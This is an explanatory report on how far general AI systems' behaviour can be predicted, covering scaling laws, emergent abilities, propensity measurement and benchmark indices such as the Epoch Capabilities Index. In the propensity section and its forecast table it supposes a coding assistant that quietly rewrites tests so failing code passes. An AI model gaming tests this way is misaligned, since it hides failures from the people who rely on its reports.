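# How far the behaviour of general AI systems can be predicted, and how well their capabilities can be measured

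## What is being predicted when we predict an AI system's behaviour?

A general AI system is an AI model, together with its tools and settings, that can do many kinds of task without being built separately for each. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known kind, but others write software, generate video or steer robots. Developers can forecast some things about such a system before it exists, especially its error at the end of training. They often learn other things only after people start using it, such as which tasks it does well, how it acts when a task goes wrong, and whether it saves people time. How predictable an AI system is therefore depends on which of these we are trying to predict.

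### How developers make a general AI system

A model is a large network of simple calculating units. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another. Programmers do not set these weights by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how models are developed in stages. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. Post-training then refines the model, partly through further examples and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that human raters prefer or that a program can verify as correct,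 such as code that passes its tests. Finally, developers add software around the model, such as a chat window, web access, filters for harmful content, and "scaffolding" that lets it plan and carry out work over many steps.

An ordinary program such as a food-delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer put that function in, but no one writes down what a generative AI system will do when a user asks it to summarise a contract. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, draws this contrast and says that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. The developer sets the conditions under which the system forms, then examines the result.

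Developers write down how they want their systems to behave. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to specify how they intend a model to operate, including the principles it should follow and the topics on which it should refuse instructions, according to a passage quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025). Such a document states an aim, but the model's weights still come out of training, so testing is needed to find out whether the system acts as the document prescribes.

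In this report, an evaluation is any planned test of what a system can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a common type of evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule so that people can compare systems.

### Six things one might predict

Suppose a developer is about to train a new coding assistant, and a software firm is considering whether to buy it. They might want to know at least six different things in advance.

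The earliest quantity to be predicted is the training error. During pre-training the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text or program, and the error (researchers call it the loss) measures how little probability it gave to the fragment that came next. Developers can estimate the loss before paying for the full run by using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating it to the computing power, data and model size used in training. Customers don't ask for a lower loss, so the figure has no commercial use in itself.

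The next quantity to predict is a benchmark score, such as the share of 500 fixed programming problems that the finished assistant will solve. This is closer to what a buyer cares about, but it is still an average over problems that somebody else picked.

The firm's own programmers will have a narrower question, such as whether the assistant will fix a particular bug in a payment program. An average score is a poor guide to this, since an assistant that solves 70% of problems might fail on nearly everything involving old payment code. Predicting success on one task requires finding features of the task that are associated with success or failure. For software work, one such feature is how long the job would take a skilled person.

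So far the question has been about capability, meaning what a system can do when it is well prompted, well equipped and trying. The fourth target is propensity, meaning what a system tends to do when it has several options. Suppose the assistant cannot make a program pass its tests. It could report the failure or quietly rewrite the tests so that the program passes. It is capable of both, so the firm cannot tell from a capability score which to expect.

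Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that the two also need different mathematics. The usual model of a capability, borrowed from the theory of school and intelligence tests, gives the probability of success on a task as

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the change from failing to succeeding, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

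P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500. The even chance of $30 is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but only someone with a moderate attitude to risk chooses it, since a reckless chooser goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10. A coding assistant similarly needs a moderate readiness to answer. If it is too ready, it invents functions for a library it does not know, and if it is not ready enough, it keeps stopping to ask permission.

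*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in experiments on six families of language models, measurements of capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. The gain appeared with the tendency to answer without the necessary knowledge, on sets of questions half of which had no answer in the text supplied. How much measuring a propensity helps depends on the task, and on other tasks a given propensity may not affect success at all.

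The fifth target is results with real users, such as how many working hours the firm will save in the six months after it buys the assistant. Predicting this also requires predicting what the programmers hand over to the assistant, how carefully they check the result, and how long they spend repairing it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

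The last kind of prediction is about effects on society. For example, if thousands of firms buy such assistants, the hiring of junior programmers may change, and so may the number of security holes in the world's software. These effects depend on rival products, wages, laws and how schools respond, almost none of which are properties of the assistant.

Each item on this list depends more on factors outside the model than the one before it. Predicting one item correctly helps only a little in predicting the next. A developer might predict the training error to within a percent and still not know whether the firm will save any time.

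### The question as it stood in 2022

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, February 2022) is the best-known statement of the contrast between the early and later items on this list. It discusses models of the generation of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator, and argues that large generative models combine two properties that seldom occur together. Their error falls predictably as developers spend more on training, and this goes loosely with better performance on many tasks. Yet nobody can say in advance which specific abilities a model will have, what people will put into it, or what it will produce. The predictability attracts investors because they can work out roughly what a given sum will buy, but they cannot foresee the consequences. The paper acknowledges that the separate points were already in the literature and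 presents their combination as its contribution.

The paper divides its thesis into four claims. The first is that models improve smoothly overall, as scaling laws describe. The second is that specific abilities can appear abruptly as models grow. In one family of code-writing models, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, after changing very little over the previous hundredfold increase. Both claims can be true because any one task is a tiny part of what the model produces, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly. The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day.

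The third claim is that because people can type anything into a language model, an ability may stay unknown until somebody happens to ask for it. The makers of a fantasy game, AI Dungeon, had adapted GPT-3 for role-play, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also reports an experiment on a use of language models that it firmly opposes, predicting which defendants in a Florida county would reoffend. Nobody had trained the models for this task. The largest, with 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly marked Black defendants as future offenders at 2.21 times the rate for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The paper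 warns that the data contain many measurement errors, so little can be inferred from the figures about real courts. But they do show that a model can have an ability, and an accompanying bias, that nobody put there on purpose or would have thought to test for.

The fourth claim is that outputs are open-ended, so the reply may be hard to foresee even when the input is fixed. When asked to say something offensive, an experimental assistant listed offences by other AI systems and got several of the facts wrong. Some harmful properties, however, follow a trend that a developer could have extrapolated. In the same part of the paper, the toxicity of the models' text, meaning how rude or disrespectful it was, rose smoothly with model size.

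The paper is best read as the origin of the question. It predates the mass use of chatbots, and its examples are text generators that answered a prompt and stopped, whereas current systems work through long jobs with tools. Its comparison with weather also doesn't settle how much must remain unknown. A day's weather can't be predicted a month ahead because small disturbances grow, and research can't remove that limit. By contrast, anyone can measure how well a finished model adds three-digit numbers. In 2022 nobody had a good method for working out the result beforehand, but that is a problem research can solve.

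### Ignorance, chance and a definition

*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) defines predictability as the extent to which one can anticipate "key validity indicators" of present and future AI "ecosystems". An ecosystem is one or more AI systems together with their users and tasks. A validity indicator is any measurable outcome that somebody cares about, such as whether an answer was correct, whether a car arrived safely or how many hours a firm saved. This definition does not require foreseeing the system's every word or action. A passenger does not need to know each turn of the steering wheel, and a firm that could foresee every line of code a coding assistant would write would not need the assistant.

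The paper's main illustration uses six imaginary self-driving cars, all with the same average success rate of 62.5%. One car's success depends only on how winding the road is, another's only on how foggy it is, and two more cars' success depends on both. The last two show no pattern that a simple rule could capture. All six would get the same score on a benchmark, but an owner who knows the road and the weather can tell when the first four are safe to use, and can't tell this for the other two.

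To put a number on this, Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability, Q, as the lowest average penalty that any available predictor can achieve:

Q = min E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)], taken over all predictors p̂ in a family F.

A predictor p̂ takes the task i, the system s and the user u, and gives probabilities for the outcome V. The rule S penalises the prediction according to how far it was from the actual outcome v. E averages the penalty over many cases, and the minimum picks out the best predictor in the family. Q therefore depends on who is predicting and with what resources. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the paper's preprint, points out that some things look unpredictable until someone finds the pattern by using a new method or thinking harder.

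A better predictor could remove uncertainty due to ignorance, which the technical literature calls epistemic, but not uncertainty due to chance, which it calls aleatoric. The preprint gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A common penalty for forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who knows the coin perfectly says 0.7 every time and scores, on average, 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21. No amount of study will improve on that. A forecaster who knows nothing about the coin and always says 0.5 scores 0.25, so complete knowledge of the coin lowers the average penalty by only 0.04.

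Predicting the coding assistant's behaviour involves both chance and ignorance. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a working program one time and a broken one the next. That is chance, at least for anyone who can't see inside the machine. Not knowing that the assistant handles old payment code badly is ignorance, which a few weeks of records would remove. Chance also matters less over many requests. The assistant's failure rate can be quite predictable even when individual failures are not, just as nobody can predict a single coin toss but the share of heads in ten thousand tosses is almost certain to be close to half.

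### What makes a prediction testable

The prediction "The new assistant will be much better at debugging" can hardly fail, because "much better" is vague. To test a prediction, we have to state it and choose a rule for scoring it before we know the outcome, then compare its score with that of a simple baseline prediction, such as "no change".

Zhou and colleagues mention the temptation to try different input and output variables until something looks predictable. Fixing the variables beforehand guards against this. The scoring rule should be one under which forecasters do best by stating the probability they really believe, such as the Brier score.

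The baseline is the condition people most often omit, and it can change how good a prediction looks. Zhou and colleagues report a study that predicted whether AI agents would succeed at navigation tasks in a simulated arena. Always predicting the most common result gave a Brier score of 0.453 (lower is better). Using the average success rate of all agents gave 0.248, and using each agent's own past rate gave 0.176. A statistical model with every available feature of the task reached 0.148. That is far better than the first baseline but only modestly better than the agent's own past rate, which anyone could look up. The same paper cites experiments in which ordinary people forecast when an AI would succeed. They averaged about 0.25, the score they would have got by answering "fifty-fifty" every time.

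Even specialists can confuse how predictable a system is with how accurate it is. One of the paper's examples is a program that sends customer complaints to one of five departments at random. The program is right 20% of the time, and the paper gives its predictability as 20% too. But the paper defines predictability as the chance of correctly foreseeing whether the program will be right, so the figure should be 80%. A forecaster who knows nothing about complaints can predict "wrong" every time and be correct in four cases out of five.

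For the coding assistant, testable versions of the six predictions might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Target | A prediction fixed in advance | A baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | Error on unseen code will end 4–6% below the last model's | The same error as the last model |
| Benchmark score | It will solve 70–75% of a fixed set of 500 problems | The last model's score |
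| Success on one task | There is an 80% chance that its repair of this bug passes every test | Its average success rate on all bugs |
| Propensity | When it cannot finish a job, it will alter the tests in fewer than 1 case in 1,000 | The last model's rate |
| Results with real users | The firm's programmers will each save 3–5 hours a week for six months | No saving |
| Effects on society | Advertised junior programming jobs will fall by 10% in two years | The present trend continues |

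The first three forecasts can be scored within hours of the model being ready. To check the propensity forecast, the firm would need thousands of failed jobs, because the predicted rate is so small, and it would have to notice each time the assistant touched the tests. Measuring the hours saved requires estimating how long the work would have taken without the assistant. Even a correct forecast in the last row would prove little about AI, because a recession could cause the same fall in job advertisements.

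## Can a model's abilities be predicted from the resources used to train it?

Developers can predict a model's training error well by running small experiments first. Predicting what the model will be able to do is harder, and attempts have had mixed results.

### How a scaling law works

Suppose a laboratory is planning a very expensive training run. Beforehand it trains a dozen or so small models by the same method and on the same mix of data, giving each a different amount of compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training). It then measures each model's loss on text kept out of the training data. If the laboratory plots loss against compute with both axes on logarithmic scales, the points usually lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to a power law:

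L(C) = aC^b

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the points. b is negative because loss falls as compute rises. The laboratory extends the line to the compute of the planned run and reads off the expected loss.

If b = −0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, roughly a million times as much. The law relates loss to compute, not dates, so a forecast by date also needs a guess about how fast budgets will grow and methods will improve.

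A pure power law can't hold forever, because it would eventually bring the loss to zero. No model can be certain of the next word in a novel, however long its training. Later formulas therefore add a floor, c:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Additional compute shrinks only the part of the loss above the floor. If the loss is 3.0 and the floor is 1.0, ten times the compute removes 11% of 2.0 and leaves a loss of 2.78, a fall of only 7%. A million times the compute would bring the loss to 2.0, where the formula without a floor gives 1.5. The curves with and without a floor can look almost the same over the range of the small experiments but give very different predictions for a large model.

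A laboratory can spend compute on a larger model or on more data, so a more detailed formula treats them separately:

L(N, D) = c + g/N^α + h/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text the model trains on), and the remaining letters are fitted numbers. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the laboratory can work out which combination of size and data gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. The two most influential studies disagreed about the best combination. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) concluded that size should grow much faster than data, while Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts that developers who followed the 2020 result trained their models on too little data, and that later researchers traced the disagreement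 to choices such as which parameters to count and how to tune the small models.

Extrapolation can be very accurate when the fit is good. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) took 245 past training runs, fitted formulas to the 221 models with up to 4 billion parameters, and predicted the loss of the larger ones. A power law missed by 1.3% on average and a slightly curved formula by 0.8%. These errors aren't negligible, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, with no floor, a 1.3% error in loss is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 30%.

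The small experiments also need to try many combinations of training settings, such as how strongly each example changes the weights, because small models are very sensitive to them. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations at each size. One appeared at 64 combinations and became accurate at 256. It extrapolated well to models about ten times larger, but extrapolating further was unreliable because separate samples of 128 runs gave very different estimates of the floor.

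### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at partial results, it predicted with high accuracy the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data.

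OpenAI also tried to predict something closer to an ability, the share of attempts in which GPT-4 would write a working program for problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks. For this it used models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k),

where E averages over the problems, and α and k are positive fitted numbers. As compute rises, the right-hand side approaches zero and the pass rate approaches 100%. OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published example, the third-easiest group, came out very close to the forecast, and four of the others did almost as well. On the easiest group GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

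OpenAI fixed this forecast in advance and extrapolated a long way, but outsiders can't repeat it because OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor the compute used to train it. The method also can't predict an ability that the small models show no sign of having. It uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, and very low pass rates are hard to estimate, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts.

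Extrapolation could also have predicted a change in the wrong direction. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds when the outcome went against them. Accuracy on this test had fallen as earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

GPT-3's arithmetic is the standard example of an ability missing from small models. Ganguli and colleagues report that every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Someone who had tested only the versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters would have seen accuracy stay just above zero and barely change with size.

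*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects dozens of such cases. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concludes that nobody could have predicted such abilities by simply extrapolating from the smaller models. One case is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance, so GPT-3's results had misled its developers.

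Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of score. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p^10. The score is 0.1% when p is 0.50, 11% when p is 0.80, and 60% when p is 0.95. The score can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply, even if the model's accuracy on each token improves steadily. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved gradually with model size.

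If this is right, an ability can appear suddenly and still be predictable. A developer who recorded the accuracy per token in small models could have extrapolated that figure to a larger model and raised it to the tenth power to predict how often the whole ten-token answer would be correct. The sudden jump still matters to users, because one wrong digit makes the answer to a sum wrong.

The same reasoning applies to GPT-3's additions. If every answer has four digits and the model gets each digit right independently, then scores of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole answers correspond to 32%, 53% and 95% on individual digits. By this measure, even the small models do better than guessing, which would get 10% of digits right. But the rise from 53% to 95% between two neighbouring model sizes is still large.

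The scoring argument does not explain some other results. Wei and colleagues had considered it a year earlier and called it "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occur on tasks where the model only picks one option, so small errors cannot compound. They also measured loss on six of the tasks with abrupt jumps and found that it improved in small models whose scores were still close to chance. The loss revealed progress that the scores missed, but it did not show at what model size the scores would rise.

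*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests this more directly by scoring models on two collections of exam questions at points throughout their training. It uses three measures: accuracy, the probability the models gave the correct answer, and the Brier score. All three began to improve only when the training loss fell below a certain threshold, even though the last two are continuous. A developer who knows the threshold can use a scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach it, but the threshold is hard to find before any model has crossed it.

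Jumps may also be partly due to chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained to do addition that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random elements of training. Their results formed separate clusters even under a continuous score, so a single run at each size may give a misleading picture of the trend.

Whether a result counts as emergent also depends heavily on the threshold used. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), points out that four models of increasing size scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall short of the threshold set by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. It also objects that performance on tasks such as modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation still jumps abruptly under a different scoring method. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's argument explains many jumps on tasks with long answers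 and all-or-nothing scoring, but it gives much weaker support for the claim that abrupt abilities do not exist.

### Why benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict from training resources, even though the answers are short and the marking is simple. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that the way the score is calculated hides the trend. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. To mark a question, the tester takes the probabilities of the listed options, rescales them to add up to one, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer.

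Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the most probable wrong option 1%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the same two options 4% and 5%. The probability of the correct option has doubled, as the falling loss would suggest, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options, and a scaling law for loss contains no information about them.

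The 2024 study measured this effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. On a set of difficult school-science questions, the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probability against the listed options reduced that share to about 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, although continuous, did not restore the lost correlation. A continuous score therefore does not by itself make a benchmark predictable, which limits the 2023 argument of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who also worked on this study.

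In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had related loss to performance, and found that performance improved smoothly as loss improved on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much for a clear fit, or showed no trend. Small changes to the experiment could also change the result. Scores on a test of common sense showed no steady improvement in one project but a clean trend in another, which had used different models and a different number of answer options. In one comparison, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which training data appeared better.

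The 39% figure applies to one set of experiments and one simple kind of formula, so it doesn't mean that the other tasks are unpredictable. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to extrapolate instead. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped formula. But the network needs the model's earlier scores as input, so it predicts how a training run will continue, not how well a model trained with given resources will perform. Average scores across many benchmarks also follow smoother trends than scores on single benchmarks, which is one reason researchers combine benchmarks into indices.

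Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the training data stays the same. Models with equal loss then have much the same abilities, even if nobody can predict what those are, according to work that Lourie and colleagues rely on in their 2026 experiments. The rule has exceptions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites models with nearly identical loss that differed substantially on tasks. The rule also does not hold when the data changes, and developers often change their data between models.

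### Reinforcement learning

The laws described so far concern pre-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later stages of training can shift scores substantially without any change in pre-training compute. This became more important once developers began to use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute for this stage grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. A forecast based on pre-training compute alone would miss any resulting gains in capability.

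Reinforcement learning also needs a different curve. Researchers usually track the share of problems the model solves, which can't exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues therefore use an S-shaped formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling the share would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, B is 1, and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). The formula gives 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 40,000 and 56% after 90,000.

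In their largest test, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training and extended it to 100,000, and the model followed the predicted curve closely. Three runs of a smaller experiment suggested a margin of error of about two percentage points on the ceiling. But the ceiling depends on the training method. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better with little computation fell behind with more.

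These predictions extrapolate to only twice the compute, whereas OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated to at least a thousand times as much. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. When the researchers trained on smaller batches of problems, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while scores on the held-out problems kept rising. A developer who accurately predicts scores on one kind of problem could therefore still be wrong about others.

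In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the curves on a newer model, Qwen3-14B, and on outside benchmarks. They fitted the curves to the first 200 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The predictions held for average scores and for mathematics, the main subject of training, but were less reliable for coding and planning.

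The same experiment compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Meta has reported steady gains of this kind in the training scores of its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026. In the experiment, the two formulas were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, so the early data did not show which one a model would later follow. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off, as the S-shaped curve predicted.

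Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested whether pre-training still helps predict a model's performance after reinforcement learning. They trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with a lower pre-training loss almost always solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.99, where 1 would mean that loss and puzzle score ranked the models identically. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. Loss therefore remains useful for forecasting, at least when the data and the method stay the same. But most runs were too short to show where performance would level off, and Shen and colleagues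 warn that the early part of the curve is not a reliable guide to that ceiling.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that predictions in deep learning typically work only within closely related settings, whereas the law of gravity applies both on Earth and to the Moon. Results for reinforcement learning fit this pattern. Cheng and colleagues found that training Qwen and Google's Gemma on the same mathematics problems changed their performance in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

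### Computing at answer time

A finished model can also do better with more compute for each answer, either to reason for longer or to make several attempts. Performance sometimes follows a regular curve as reasoning gets longer. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) accurately extrapolates the error rate on a mathematics contest as reasoning length increases, using results that other researchers had already collected.

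For repeated attempts there is an exact formula. If a model solves a problem with probability R on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − R)^N.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (R = 5%), the chance of at least one correct answer is 40% in ten attempts and 99.4% in a hundred. Pass@N is the average of this chance over a benchmark's problems, where N is the number of attempts. It counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so it reflects practical ability only where something, such as a program's tests, can pick out the correct attempt.

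An average score for single attempts is not enough to calculate Pass@N. For example, a model could score 5% on two benchmarks, but have a 5% chance of solving each problem on the first, while on the second it always solves the same 5% of problems and never solves the rest. With a hundred attempts per problem, it would score 99.4% on the first benchmark and 5% on the second.

Real benchmarks lie between these extremes. On a planning task called BoxNet, Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B solved 3.8% of problems per attempt before reinforcement learning. If every problem had been equally hard, the model would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts, but it solved only 34%. Training on mathematics raised the single-attempt score to 9.9% and the score with 1,024 attempts to 51%. On many other tests, especially in mathematics, the same kind of training raised the single-attempt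 score but lowered the score with 1,024 attempts. Whether the trained model is better than the original can therefore depend on how many attempts each is given.

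## How is general capability measured?

The ranking of two models can depend on the benchmark as well as on the number of attempts. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares the software company's new coding model with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks done from a computer's command line, SWE-2 scores 92.8% and Fable 5.1 scores 91.4%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scores 27.3% and Fable 5.1 55.8%. The first two scores are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for them to differ, so a buyer who saw only those scores would think the models were about equal.

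General capability is how well a system does across many kinds of task. No single score measures it, so researchers estimate it indirectly. They combine many benchmarks into an index, measure the length of tasks a system can complete, or ask practitioners what they would accept. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) points out that a benchmark can show that a model does badly on certain tasks without showing why.

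### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Schools have long had to compare pupils who sat different exams. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applies the same method to AI, with systems as the pupils and tasks as the questions. The basic formula is the capability curve from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, written out in full:

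P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty on the same scale, and a, the discrimination, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. For a task with b = 2 and a = 1, a system with θ = 2 has a 50% chance of success, one with θ = 3 has 73%, and one with θ = 4 has 88%. If a were 2, the system with θ = 3 would have an 88% chance.

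The research group Epoch AI uses this formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as a single large question, so P becomes the expected score on the whole benchmark. Only the difference between θ and b affects the result, so the numbers on the scale are arbitrary until two of them are fixed. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

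The index can compare systems that have no test in common, as an invented example shows. Suppose a is 0.1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. System A, at 130 on the scale, takes both and scores 50% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. The easy benchmark's difficulty is therefore 130, and the hard one's is about 150, since a gap of 20 points gives a score of 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. System B takes only the easy benchmark and scores 27%, which puts it at 120. System C takes only the hard one and scores 50%, which puts it at 150. C is therefore 30 points ahead of B, a comparison that is possible only because A took both tests.

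Nobody knows the slopes beforehand either, so Epoch AI estimates every ability, difficulty and slope at once from all the scores it has. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which does not use release dates or training compute. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an index value, because scores near 0% or 100% hardly narrow down its ability. Each value has a 90% interval and can change when Epoch adds results for other models.

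The same rise on the index can mean a much larger gain on one benchmark than on another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21).

### Is there one general ability?

Systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and without this pattern a single index would not make sense. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which the average correlations between pairs of tests were 0.56 and 0.73. Researchers summarise such correlations with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*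 (2026) applied it to 156 language models and ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, and every benchmark had a loading (its correlation with the factor) above 0.76.

These figures are high, but abilities can still be uneven. Squaring a loading gives the share of a benchmark's variation that the factor explains, so a loading of 0.76 leaves 42% unexplained. An earlier analysis of twelve tests, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found that a single factor did not fit the data well. Its final model had a general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variation, and a weaker factor for a narrower group of tests.

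The choice of models also affects the result. Vocabulary and arithmetic are strongly correlated among children aged five to fifteen because older children are better at both, but the correlation is weaker among children of the same age. Similarly, a sample of 156 language models includes weak and strong ones, whereas a firm usually chooses between a few of the strongest, for which the general factor is less informative. Common causes in training can also produce a general factor without any general ability, for example if developers who spend more on mathematics data also spend more on code. Correlations therefore can't settle whether the factor in the 2023 analysis indicates intelligence or achievement, which is the question in its title.

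The benchmarks may also be too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* attributes its result partly to the limitations of current tests, many of which measure the same thing. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that no single scale of difficulty can represent tests that are trivial for people but hard for models, so it estimates four abilities for each system.

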